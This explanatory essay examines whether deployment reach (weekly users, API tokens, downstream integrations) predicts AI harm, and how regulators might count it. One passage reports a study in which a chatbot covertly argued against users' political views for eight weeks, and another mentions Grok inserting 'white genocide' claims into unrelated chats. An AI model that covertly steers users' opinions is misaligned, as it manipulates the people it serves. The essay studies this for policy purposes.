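# Deployment reach as a proxy for AI harm potential

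## What reach measures and why regulators use proxies for risk

The reach of an AI system is how widely people and organizations use it. Some laws attach extra duties to systems with many users, on the theory that a widely used system can do more harm than an obscure one. Some harms do grow roughly in proportion to the number of users, but for others the number of users is a poor guide.

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for the company, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. A hypothetical scoring program in a welfare agency has only 300 users, all of them officials, but its score largely determines whether a claimant gets benefits. If each official handles twenty claims a day, the program scores 1.5 million claims over a working year of 250 days. A bad answer from ChatGPT will often waste a few minutes of someone's time, while a wrong score can leave a family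 unable to pay its rent.

The chatbot has four million times as many users as the welfare program, but the harm the two can do probably doesn't differ by anything like that factor. Each use of the welfare program is probably more dangerous than each use of the chatbot. But people use the chatbot far more often, sometimes to talk about illness, debt or suicide, so its total harm may not be small.

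### What the count includes

Reach usually means one of three counts. The most familiar is the number of different people who use a service in a given period. Companies tend to publish weekly figures, while laws more often rely on monthly active users, often averaged over six months.

Counting API calls captures use outside a chatbot window. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. For example, a bank's software can pass a customer's question to an AI model and get an answer back. A regulator can also count downstream integrations, the products and processes that other companies build on the model.

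These counts can grow at very different rates. At its 2025 developer conference, OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, 4 million developers who had built with its technology, and API traffic of 6 billion tokens per minute (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one). In 2026 it announced more than 900 million weekly users and more than 15 billion API tokens per minute. Users had grown by roughly an eighth while API traffic had reached two and a half times its earlier level, so the user count alone would have greatly understated the growth.

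Counts of business customers also don't show how much each business uses a model. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models reached more than one billion active users and more than two million businesses, as CTV News reported. The business total would count a bakery that uses a model to write its menu the same as an insurer that runs every claim through one.

A direct user gives an AI system an input and receives its response. An affected person is anyone whose life the system's output affects, whether or not they use it themselves. The insurer's customers are affected persons, though they may never have used an AI system. In the welfare agency, the officials are the direct users, and the claimants, who have far more at stake, are affected persons. ChatGPT also has affected persons, such as a job applicant whose résumé a manager pastes into the chat window. User counts leave out the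 customers, the claimants and the applicant.

Reach also depends on whether regulators count users of a model or of a product. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define a "model" as the trained parameters and source code, and a "system" as everything around them, such as the API and the calls to other software. They add that the field has no agreed boundary between the two and that regulators need to set one. The choice greatly affects measured reach. ChatGPT is a product with its own user count, but its underlying model may also be used in thousands of other companies' products. Adding up the users of all these products would count many people several times.

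### Why regulators do not simply measure harm

Regulators care about a system's reach only because it might indicate harm potential, meaning how likely the system is to cause harm and how large that harm could be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk the same way and describes industries where regulators limit risk directly. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

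AI has no equivalent yet. Regulators could wait and count the damage, which would measure harm directly instead of through a proxy. Heim and Koessler object that nobody has this information before deployment, and that incidents can't be undone once they have accumulated. Their objection is strongest for large or irreversible harms. For small, recurring harms, such as a shopping assistant misquoting prices, waiting and counting is a reasonable policy.

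The other option is to estimate the harm in advance. Heim and Koessler regard risk estimates as the ideal basis for deciding on safety measures, but they consider current estimates highly immature. There is little historical data on general-purpose AI, and it can go wrong in an enormous number of ways, so estimators have to rely on models and expert judgment and may overlook an important scenario.

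*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) shows how much work it takes to estimate harm directly. Its method for misuse, where an AI system helps a person cause harm, begins by breaking a risk such as cyberattack into representative scenarios. For each scenario, the analyst builds a risk model that separates the harm people would cause without AI from the additional harm that AI makes possible. The analyst then picks indicators of the system's capability, such as benchmark scores, and maps them onto the risk model's parameters. The resulting estimate of expected harm depends on both what the system can do and the conditions under which its developer releases it. Even this method relies on benchmark scores as a proxy for capability.

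Each of those steps is open to dispute. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes risk estimates as subjective, varying with the stakeholder and with cultural notions of risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that a limit on estimated risk may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. Even a regulator with a trustworthy estimate would have no official figure to compare it with. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, finds that no major regulatory framework has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms.

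So regulators use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one they cannot measure directly. They then set a threshold for it, above which extra legal duties apply.

### What makes a proxy good

Heim and Koessler developed their criteria for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model and the most common threshold in AI law, but the criteria apply just as well to reach. A good proxy rises and falls with the risk. Officials can measure it cheaply and early, ideally before deployment. Outsiders can check it, and companies cannot easily lower it without also making the system less dangerous. Heim and Koessler add that a proxy should track a developer's resources, so that the regulatory burden falls on companies able to bear it.

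They also rated a range of possible measures against these criteria, in what they call a first-pass ranking. Their ratings for the number of users, for risk estimates and for harm itself show why a regulator might be drawn to a user count:

| Criterion | Number of users | Risk estimates | Observed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | High for some risks, low for others | High | High |
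| Ease of measurement | High | Low | Low |
| Difficulty of circumvention | High | Medium | Medium |
| Measurable before deployment | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Verifiable by outsiders | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Correlation with cost | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high |

User count scores well on practicality but poorly on tracking risk, which is the reason for using a proxy at all. Some of its practicality scores also seem too high. Counting users is easy for an app that requires an account, but much harder for a model built into other companies' software, where the developer may never learn how many people use it.

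Heim and Koessler themselves stress that the weakness of reach is timing. A company planning a launch can guess at its future audience, but the guess may be badly wrong, and before development there is usually nothing to base one on. A duty that depends on reach will therefore tend to take effect after the public is already using the system. That delay matters little for harms that build up gradually, but a great deal if a disaster could happen in the first week of use.

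A user count is also a poor measure of what a company can afford. Training a very large model requires a great deal of money, but a small team can attract millions of users with a product built on someone else's model. A reach threshold could then subject that team to duties designed for a much larger company.

### Two kinds of error

Any threshold will misclassify some systems, either by putting legal duties on one that poses little danger or by missing a dangerous one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) attributes both errors to the fact that thresholds draw a sharp line while most risks vary continuously, and that they must rest on something measurable even when the underlying risk is only partly so. For example, the EU's rule for online platforms applies from 45 million monthly users, so a service with 44 million escapes duties that a near-identical service with 46 million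 must meet.

Changing the threshold trades one error for the other. A lower threshold covers more of the harmless systems, which burdens companies and the officials who must read their paperwork. A higher one exempts more of the dangerous systems, which exposes the public to more harm. But even if a legislator cut a threshold from 45 million users to one million, or to ten thousand, the welfare agency's program, with its 300 officials, would still fall below it, along with a huge number of trivial apps. A user threshold low enough to include that program would cover practically every system.

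A system below a regulatory threshold may be no safer than one above it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticizes the EU's AI Act on this ground, because the Act reserves some of its heaviest duties for the most advanced general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many tasks and fit into many products. It argues that such thresholds serve practical policy purposes, but that models outside them can still produce systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect society as a whole. It also identifies a "moving target problem": when a stronger model appears, an older one can lose its classification even though its risks and uses have not changed. A threshold based on reach handles this better, because an older model that keeps its hundreds of millions of users stays above it no matter how many stronger models come out.

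### Filter or verdict

How much these errors matter depends on what happens to a system that crosses the threshold. Regulators can use the threshold as a first filter to pick out systems that deserve a closer look, or they can treat every system above it as dangerous and restrict it.

Heim and Koessler argue that crude proxies should serve as an initial filter. The cruder the proxy, the lighter and less final the duties attached to it should be, and burdensome or definitive requirements should wait for better evidence. For example, when the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk, it first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant has passed a set level, and does a thorough assessment only if it has. They read the EU's 45-million-user rule the same way, as showing only that a service should be examined, since one of the duties it triggers is to assess risks.

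*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar argument about thresholds based on computing power and cost. If a developer that crosses the threshold only has to register its system with the government, a poor proxy does little damage, and the government learns much more about the industry. But rules that prevent companies from deploying certain models in certain ways need careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that officials can revise over time.

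Using a threshold as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless systems, since a harmless service loses only the time and money it spends on a risk assessment. It doesn't address the complaint that thresholds miss harmful systems, because a system that never reaches the filter gets no closer look and nobody discovers the mistake. Heim and Koessler therefore don't rely on one filter for the whole law. For bias and discrimination in education, hiring and public services, they want rules that depend on what a system is for, whatever its size. Such rules would cover the welfare program.

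### Total harm, harm rate and worst case

To say that reach "predicts harm" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

The claim that reach is a proxy for harm may mean that reach predicts a system's total harm. This is the most plausible version, because more use creates more occasions on which harm could occur, such as conversations, decisions or miles driven. Heim and Koessler accept it for accidents, and to some extent for misuse, since a larger user base is more likely to include somebody with bad intentions.

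There is much less reason to expect reach to predict the harm rate, which is the number of harmful events divided by exposure. The aviation limit is a rate, so an airline that doubles its flights can still meet it even though its expected number of accidents doubles. For AI systems, the rate could rise or fall as use spreads. More capable models attract wider use and heavier reliance, which makes their failures more serious, but they also tend to be more accurate. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that nobody had the data to say which effect is larger.

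The worst possible case depends on severity, or how bad a single harmful event can be. One competent attacker with the right tool might make a catastrophe more likely, which a billion users asking for recipes would not. Heim and Koessler doubt that the number of users tracks the risk of a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, or the risks that arise before release. For example, a thief who copies a model from its developer's servers the week before launch can misuse it while its user count is still zero.

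## How harm grows with the number of users

The total harm to expect from an AI system over a given period is the product of three factors:

Expected harm = exposure × harm rate × severity

A user count is a rough guide to exposure, the number of occasions for harm, and no guide at all to the other two.

Two hypothetical systems show how much factors other than the number of users can matter. A chatbot has 100 million users and harms one in a million of them each month, or 100 people. A benefits program has 100 users, all officials, who use it to judge 50,000 people a month. It harms 5% of those people, or 2,500. The chatbot has a million times as many users, but the program does 25 times as much harm if every harm is equally severe.

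Accounting for severity could reverse the order. Suppose the program's typical error delays a payment by two weeks, while in the chatbot's typical case of harm, a user with chest pain stays at home on its advice. Anyone who thinks one such case is worse than 25 late payments should rank the chatbot as more harmful. That is a moral judgment, and counting users or incidents can't settle it.

Exposure and harm rate also have to use the same unit. Dividing the program's 2,500 harms by its 100 officials gives 25 harms per user, which can't be a probability. The people at risk are the claimants, so the exposure is 50,000 claimants.

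Models of deliberate misuse also estimate harm by multiplication, but they count attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* multiplies the number of attack attempts in a year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm of a success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. Neither model includes the total number of users. The closest thing in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* is a multiplier for how the developer releases the model. It is 1 for a public API, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The multiplier reflects how easily an attacker can get and modify the model, not how popular it is.

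### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Analysts of other risks break them into more parts. *Disaster risk* (2017), a definition from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), describes potential losses as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. In a flood, the hazard is the water and the exposure is the people and buildings in its path. Vulnerability is how easily the water harms them, and capacity is how well the people and the authorities can cope.

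Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, distinguish a hazard, which is a source of danger, from a risk, which includes the chance that the danger causes damage. In their example, the ocean is the same hazard for everyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the liner Queen Elizabeth. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, applies similar reasoning to industrial sites. Two identical plants have the same hazard, but an accident has worse consequences if the plant is beside a town.

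The harm an AI system can cause depends on who uses it as well as how many people do. Ten million distressed teenagers asking a model for advice are in much more danger than ten million adults asking it for recipes, though the reach is the same. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for estimating AI risk, allows for this by letting the same system have different levels of risk for different users and settings. Harm also depends on people's capacity to respond when something goes wrong. A wrong benefits decision does less damage where claimants can appeal and get an answer within days. A regulator who ranks systems by number of users alone assumes that hazard, vulnerability and capacity vary much less between systems than reach does.

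### What happens when the number of users doubles

Twice as many users means twice the harm only if the harm rate and the severity stay the same as the system grows. A common way to relax that assumption is to give the number of users an exponent:

Harm = a × (users)ᵇ

Here a is a constant, and the exponent b sets the shape of the curve.

| Exponent b | Harm when users double | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
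| 1 | Doubles | Independent accidents |
| 0.6 | Rises by about 52% | Safety improves as use spreads |
| 1.5 | Rises by about 183% | Users influence one another |
| 0 | Stays the same | One capable attacker is enough |

The proportional case, with an exponent of 1, fits mistakes that are independent and equally likely in every conversation. A mistake that occurs once per million conversations will happen about 1,000 times in a billion. A company that tests 1,000 conversations before launch has a 0.1% chance of seeing it. The chance of at least one occurrence is 63% after a million conversations, and an occurrence is practically certain after ten million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula for the chance of at least one failure, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all queries, where p is each query's own chance of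 failing.

Real queries differ greatly in p. Jones and colleagues measured it for queries seeking instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They took the ten riskiest queries in a small test set, converted each p into the score −log(−log p), and found that the highest score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line predicts how risky the worst query will be in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. So wider use brings more failures and also exposes the model to the wordings most likely to make it fail. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) likewise finds that rewording a harmful request can change the chance of a harmful answer, so a test of any single wording is a poor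 guide to deployment.

Cycling is a well-measured example of harm growing more slowly than the number of users. Aldred, Goel and colleagues (2017), in *Contextualising Safety in Numbers*, compared the number of people who cycled to work in 202 areas of Britain with the number of cyclists killed or seriously injured there. Areas with more cyclists had more of these casualties, but fewer per cyclist. Casualties rose in proportion to the number of cyclists raised to a power between roughly 0.4 and 0.75, depending on the year and on whether the model adjusted for population. Researchers still debate the cause. Drivers may be more careful where they see bicycles every day, or those areas may have better cycle lanes.

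For an AI system, the curve would most likely flatten because developers fix faults as users find them. Suppose a new chatbot harms one in 100,000 of its first million users, or 10 people. The developer fixes the fault after they complain, and the rate falls to one in a million for the next 99 million users, harming 99 more. The total is 109 people, instead of the 1,000 expected without the fix. The curve would also flatten if the people most at risk signed up first, as very lonely people might with a companion chatbot.

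But growth can bring in people who are more at risk. Between 2001 and 2011, British areas where cycling grew were more likely to become safer, yet the national rate of deaths and serious injuries per cycle commuter rose by about 4%. Aldred and colleagues attribute this partly to growth in areas that were already riskier. Similarly, a chatbot that spreads from office workers to children could become more dangerous per user even as its developer improves it.

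Harm can grow faster than the number of users when many small effects add up to one large one. In an election, for example, shifted votes have no effect until there are enough of them to change the winner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review, treats risks from widespread deployment as a separate category from misuse and malfunction.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how large such shifts might be. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to use one of several versions of a chatbot for eight weeks. One version covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening. They treated a question about a $1,500 monthly payment as a hypothetical ballot and estimated that this version had moved the vote by about 1 percentage point, though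 the estimate was too noisy to rule out zero.

Suppose the 1 point effect is accurate and a ballot measure is on course to lose by 60,000 votes. Each voter who switches from no to yes closes the gap by two. If 2 million voters use the chatbot, 20,000 of them switch, which closes the gap by 40,000, and the measure still fails. If 4 million use it, the gap closes by 80,000 and the measure passes.

The same experiment gives reason to doubt that total users is the right number for this calculation. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to steer people toward economic topics. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued its case moved the hypothetical vote by 21 points. The relevant measure of exposure for persuasion is therefore the number of political conversations,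 which may be a small fraction of all use.

Effects might also build up within one person. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that modest effects can become serious when they persist or reinforce one another. They draw this possibility from research on social media and present it as something to investigate. A monthly user count would miss such a build-up because it treats a person's first month and thirtieth month alike. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign of a build-up, though they tested only one policy over eight weeks. Their weekly estimates stayed close to zero. Users whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings encountered its arguments more than twice as often as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but they didn't change their minds any more than the others did.

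Users can also influence one another. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, studied an election-day message that Facebook showed to a randomly chosen majority of its American users in 2012. They estimated that it brought about 90,000 people to the polls directly and another 180,000 through close friends of people who saw it. A harmful message, such as a false rumor, could spread between the same friends.

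This spillover makes the curve steeper only if people gain more connections as a network grows. In the 2012 estimate, each person had about five close friends on the site. If the number of users doubles, the indirect effect doubles if that average stays at five and quadruples if the average doubles too. A similar experiment in 2010, when Facebook was smaller, produced fewer direct votes (60,000) but more indirect ones (280,000) than the 2012 experiment, so the two experiments together give no evidence of a steeper curve.

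The last row of the table covers harms that need only one capable attacker. Someone who will seek out the best tool available can do as much damage with a system that has ten thousand users as with one that has a billion. Misuse by less determined people probably depends on reach, because petty fraudsters tend to use whatever system is already on their phones.

### When reach ranks systems well

A regulator may not need to know how much harm a system does, only which systems do more than others. Let h be the expected harm per user, so that harm = reach × h. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

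log harm = log reach + log h

Suppose that log reach and log h each have a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, so that a typical system differs from the average by a factor of about 30 on each. If the two vary independently, their variances add, and the correlation between log reach and log harm is

1.5 / √(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 0.71

Reach would then account for half of the variation in log harm. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, the system with more users in a random pair is also the more harmful one 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

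Widely used systems may also be safer per user, because their developers have more money and more complaints to learn from. If the correlation between log reach and log h is −0.5, the correlation between log reach and log harm falls to 0.5. The table adds two more cases, each changing one of the original assumptions.

| Assumption | Correlation of log reach with log harm | Chance that the more used of two systems is the more harmful |
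|---|---|---|
| Reach and harm per user independent, both with a spread of 1.5 | 0.71 | 75% |
| Widely used systems safer per user (correlation −0.5) | 0.50 | 67% |
| Similar products (spread of harm per user only 0.5) | 0.95 | 90% |
| Systems of similar size (spread of reach only 0.3) | 0.20 | 56% |

Reach therefore works well for ranking the potential harm of systems that do the same kind of thing for the same kind of people, such as general-purpose chatbots. But any threshold has to separate systems with similar numbers of users, and reach ranks those badly.

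All these inputs are illustrative. Estimating them from real data would require usage counts and severity-weighted harm counts for a broad sample of AI systems over the same months. Robotaxi operators can already match crashes to miles driven, but for most AI systems the company holds the usage logs while hospitals, courts and complaint offices record the harms. The sample would also have to include obscure systems, because a list of famous products would understate how much reach varies.

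Changing what counts as reach would also help. If a regulator counts the 50,000 people the benefits program assesses instead of the 100 officials, the harm per person counted drops from 25 to 0.05. That is still far above the chatbot's one in a million, but the ratio between the two is 500 times smaller.

### Expected harm and the worst case

Everything so far concerns expected harm, which averages over good and bad outcomes. Suppose one AI system harms 100 people every month, and a second usually harms nobody but has a one-in-10,000 chance each month of harming a million. Both have an expected harm of 100 people a month.

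Kaplan and Garrick consider "probability times consequence" a misleading definition of risk because it would equate these two systems. They define risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a possible event, its probability and its consequences. From these they draw a curve showing, for every level of damage, the probability of at least that much. The curve for the first system ends at 100 people, while the curve for the second is very low but extends to a million.

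Work on AI risk often uses average, or expected, harm. CENTRY defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* builds its misuse thresholds on expected harm. An average is easier to compare between companies, but it doesn't show whether the harms happen gradually or all at once. A legal system that can compensate 100 people a month would probably fail a million people who needed help in the same week.

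Regulators of other dangerous industries often set two limits for this reason. Koessler and colleagues describe one on the risk of death to an individual and another on the risk that a single event kills many people. The second limit varies widely by industry and country. The acceptable yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Some AI laws also single out large events. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by damage of more than $1 billion, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that this damage must come from a single incident rather than add up over a year. A chatbot that helped strangers commit a million separate $2,000 frauds would contribute to $2 billion in losses without meeting that definition.

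### Independent and shared mistakes

Whether a system's harms arrive steadily or all at once depends largely on whether its mistakes are independent. Suppose the hypothetical chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of its 100 million users each month. If these harms are independent, the monthly total will nearly always be between about 80 and 120. An insurer could price that risk, and a regulator could notice if the total rose to 200.

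Now suppose that each month there is a one-in-10,000 chance of a faulty update that reaches everyone and harms 1% of users, or a million people. The expected harm is again 100 people a month, but we could learn almost nothing about the danger from years of clean records. If the number of users doubles, independent mistakes harm twice as many people on average, and the monthly total becomes more predictable because its typical variation falls from 10% of the average to about 7%. A shared mistake is no more likely than before, but it harms twice as many people.

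Copies of an AI model are especially prone to making the same mistakes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that parallel copies need not produce independent outputs, and that systems built on the same model, data or infrastructure may share its weaknesses. Velez and colleagues note that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into different users' conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

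A shared fault is also easier to repair, since a company that runs its own model can fix it for every user at once. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that developers of open-weight models cannot do this, because they have no practical way to withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

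## Counting users, API calls and downstream integrations

The companies that offer an AI model hold most of the data on how many people use it. A regulator that relies on reach has to decide which numbers to request, which companies must supply them and how to add them up. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to do this in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, to help officials apply the EU's AI Act.

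One definition of a model's reach is its number of direct users, including developers whose programs call it. This excludes people who are only affected by its output, such as readers of an AI-written article, because otherwise nearly every internet user would be within reach of every major model, and the number would be useless to a regulator. That is a good reason to exclude readers, but a weaker one for excluding welfare claimants scored by a model, since the agency knows exactly how many people it has scored.

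### A monthly report on each model

Each large provider would send officials a file every month with up to three numbers for each general-purpose model it offers:

- registered users who sent the model more than N requests through a website or app;
- IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) from which people without accounts sent more than N requests;
- API customers who sent more than N requests.

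Officials would then add up the figures from all providers for each model. Röttger and colleagues don't set N, the number of requests needed to count as a user, but they want it above one, to exclude people who try a model once, and low enough to include casual users. If a search engine adds a chatbot that 50 million people try once and 5 million use regularly, the chatbot's reach is 55 million when N is one and 5 million when N is two.

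In this scheme, the provider is whoever lets people use the model, which isn't always the company that made it. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's Claude models through its cloud service, so Amazon would report the people who use Claude there, and Anthropic would report its own users.

Small providers would be exempt from reporting. Röttger and colleagues expect a cutoff in the thousands of users, which would leave hundreds of providers reporting. They suggest that a model's total user count should matter legally only once it reaches the millions. Nobody knows how users are divided among providers, so officials would collect reports for several months before setting either threshold. They leave open whether the AI Act allows officials to demand such reports.

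User counts don't measure how much each person uses a model. ChatGPT users send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first, according to TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026), a Chinese report on an OpenAI announcement. A service could therefore create many more occasions for harm while its number of users stays flat.

Röttger and colleagues also assume that officials can't know anything about the content of conversations. This fits badly with their main concern, that a popular model's biases could gradually shift public opinion, because the scheme would not show how many conversations touch on politics.

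### People without accounts and services with several models

IP addresses give a rougher count of users than accounts do. Someone who uses a chatbot at home, at work and over a mobile network can appear as three people, and a VPN, which sends traffic through another company's server, can add more. Röttger and colleagues mention only this overcounting, but hundreds of people at a school or office may also share one address, which makes the count too low. Even with good data, companies and regulators can disagree about which visitors are users, as the online retailer Zalando and the European Commission have done in court.

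Counting also gets harder when one service runs several models. Google's Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users, but since October 9, 2026, free accounts have had only Flash-Lite, a lighter model. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Google offers its stronger Gemini 4 Argon only to paying consumers. Gemini 4 Argon's reach through the app is therefore the number of subscribers who use it, and Google's earnings documents don't give a subscriber count.

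Some services use software to pick a model for each request. Such a service might have 100 million users who each send ten requests a month, with the software passing nine of the ten to a cheap model and the hardest one to a powerful model. If people count as users of a model only when they send it more than one request a month, the cheap model has 100 million users and the powerful model has none. If a single request is enough, each model has 100 million users, and adding the two figures gives 200 million.

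New versions also split the count. Ramp, a business credit card company, estimates AI spending from the billing data of 70,000 companies. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Ramp's figures for July 2026, which list ten versions of Claude. The leading version took only 28% of the spending on Anthropic's models. If a law treats every version as a separate model, a developer could have a very large audience without any single model reaching the threshold.

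### Downloads, stars and surveys

Röttger and colleagues considered and rejected several kinds of public data that officials might use instead of company reports. These included download counts on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where a star works like a bookmark. They also rejected search volume, news coverage, academic citations and social media mentions.

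Counts of stars, downloads and forum posts measure popularity in some sense, but they don't show how many people used a model in a given month, or how many of those people were in the EU. They also can't show when a model has fallen back below a threshold. A star, for example, stays on a project after the person who gave it stops using the model. Closed models have no downloads to count, and a company could easily inflate the number of forum posts about its product.

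Surveys can't replace company figures under the AI Act, because the Act's duties apply to models, and most people know that they use ChatGPT but not which model or version answered them. Officials would also have to question a large, representative sample of Europeans about once a month, because a model's audience can change quickly. Röttger and colleagues accept that a survey might give reasonable estimates for a product or a family of models. Surveys are therefore a useful check on company figures where a law covers services.

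Firms that track web and app traffic offer another partial check. ChatGPT's app had one billion monthly users in May 2026, according to outside data reported in Dunya News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* (2026), which fits the billion active users that OpenAI announced in July. But these trackers miss most business use. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, a web traffic analysis published on the OECD's AI policy site, excludes API use and AI embedded in other products. That omission is large for a company like Anthropic, which gets about 45% of its revenue from its API business, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*.

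### How API counts mislead

An API provider can see its own customers and the calls they make, but often not the people those customers serve. In a hypothetical month, a model has the following API traffic:

| Who calls the model | API customers | Calls | People who use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phone company's support chatbot | 1 | 40 million | 8 million |
| An archivist's program that sorts old newspaper articles | 1 | 60 million | 1 |
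| Hobbyist programmers | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,002 | 100.1 million | About 8 million |

Suppose an AI developer's customers are hobbyists, an archivist and a phone company. The hobbyists make up nearly all the customers, the archivist makes most of the API calls, and the phone company serves nearly all the people the developer's model reaches. If the phone company switched to a rival's model, the developer would lose 0.1% of its customers and 40% of its calls, but more than 99.9% of the people its model reaches.

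Real traffic is just as hard to interpret. In late 2025, Google reported that nearly 150 of its cloud customers had each processed about a trillion tokens over the previous 12 months, according to CRN Asia's *Google's CEO Pichai on six key product areas for business users*. Counting customers would give about 150 users. If a typical exchange takes 2,000 tokens, each customer ran about 500 million exchanges in that period. Those could be conversations with millions of shoppers, or a program processing scanned documents that nobody reads.

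Röttger and colleagues reject counting calls because one customer may make many. They also reject counting API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software, because one customer can create many keys and a key isn't specific to one model. They prefer to count customers, but concede that this may sometimes fall far short of the true number of users. They would therefore have the phone company report its 8 million users itself, since it runs the chat window.

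Requiring companies to report once their user numbers reach a cutoff is sensible for large companies, but it could miss a model's use in many small products. If the cutoff is 5,000 users and 2,000 companies each have a 4,000-user app built on the same model, none of them has to report. The official count then leaves out up to 8 million people.

### Counting the same person twice

Adding up reports from many providers can also make the total too high. A person may use one model through ChatGPT, a coding tool and a bank's website, and all three companies would report that person. Someone who uses both a single provider's chat window and its API may also be counted twice. The phone company would appear once as an API customer, in addition to its 8 million users.

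Röttger and colleagues expect the overall effect to be negligible. They are clearly right about the phone company, which adds one to a count of millions. Overlap between products is probably a bigger problem, especially for the most popular models. The OECD analysis had to remove people who visited more than one of the three leading chatbots, and it assumes that people who use smaller chatbots almost always also use one of those three. Those chatbots run on different models, so the overlap doesn't directly distort a count for any one model. But it suggests that AI users tend to use several products, and many products share a model.

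Some duplicates are easier to remove than others. According to *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of OpenAI's developer conference, the company announced in September 2026 that people can sign in to 16 partner companies' products with a ChatGPT account. OpenAI could recognize these people and count each of them once. To find duplicates among users of the bank's website, the bank and OpenAI would have to compare customer lists, and the loss of privacy would probably be worse than an inflated count.

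### Users and tokens rank companies differently

OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users are the largest published audience, and more than 100 million people now pay for ChatGPT, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg. Google counts its billion Gemini users monthly, so its total includes people who open the app once a month and would appear in only about one weekly count in four. OpenAI's lead is therefore larger than the two figures suggest. For the EU, OpenAI reported about 159 million average monthly users in April 2026, but for ChatGPT Search alone, as Brandstätter (2026) noted in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*.

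The ranking by tokens looks different. Google's API processed 16 billion tokens a minute in the first quarter of 2026, about the same as the more than 15 billion that OpenAI announced that year. By October, Google's API traffic had reached nearly 32 billion, more than four times its level a year earlier, while the Gemini app's monthly users had grown by only 54%.

Revenue has to serve as a rough substitute for Anthropic's token count. Willison, citing the *Financial Times*, put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $65 billion for July 2026, compared with just over $40 billion for OpenAI in August. The user shares below are forecasts for 2026 by the research firm Emarketer, published in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

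| Company | Share of US internet users who use its chatbot | API tokens per minute, early 2026 | Annualized revenue, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 36.6% | More than 15 billion | More than $40 billion |
| Google (Gemini) | 27.4% | 16 billion | n/a |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 5.4% | n/a | $65 billion |

Anthropic is a distant third in users but well ahead of OpenAI in revenue, because businesses pay it for heavy use. A regulator who ranked AI companies by users alone would badly underestimate how much work people and companies give to Claude.

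Revenue is an imperfect measure of usage because it includes subscriptions and prices change quickly. According to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing states that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If a customer switched and kept doing the same work, revenue from that customer would fall sharply even though their usage had not. Token counts are also imperfect because Google and OpenAI may not count in the same way, and API traffic excludes what people type into the companies' own apps.

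### What tokens measure when agents make the calls

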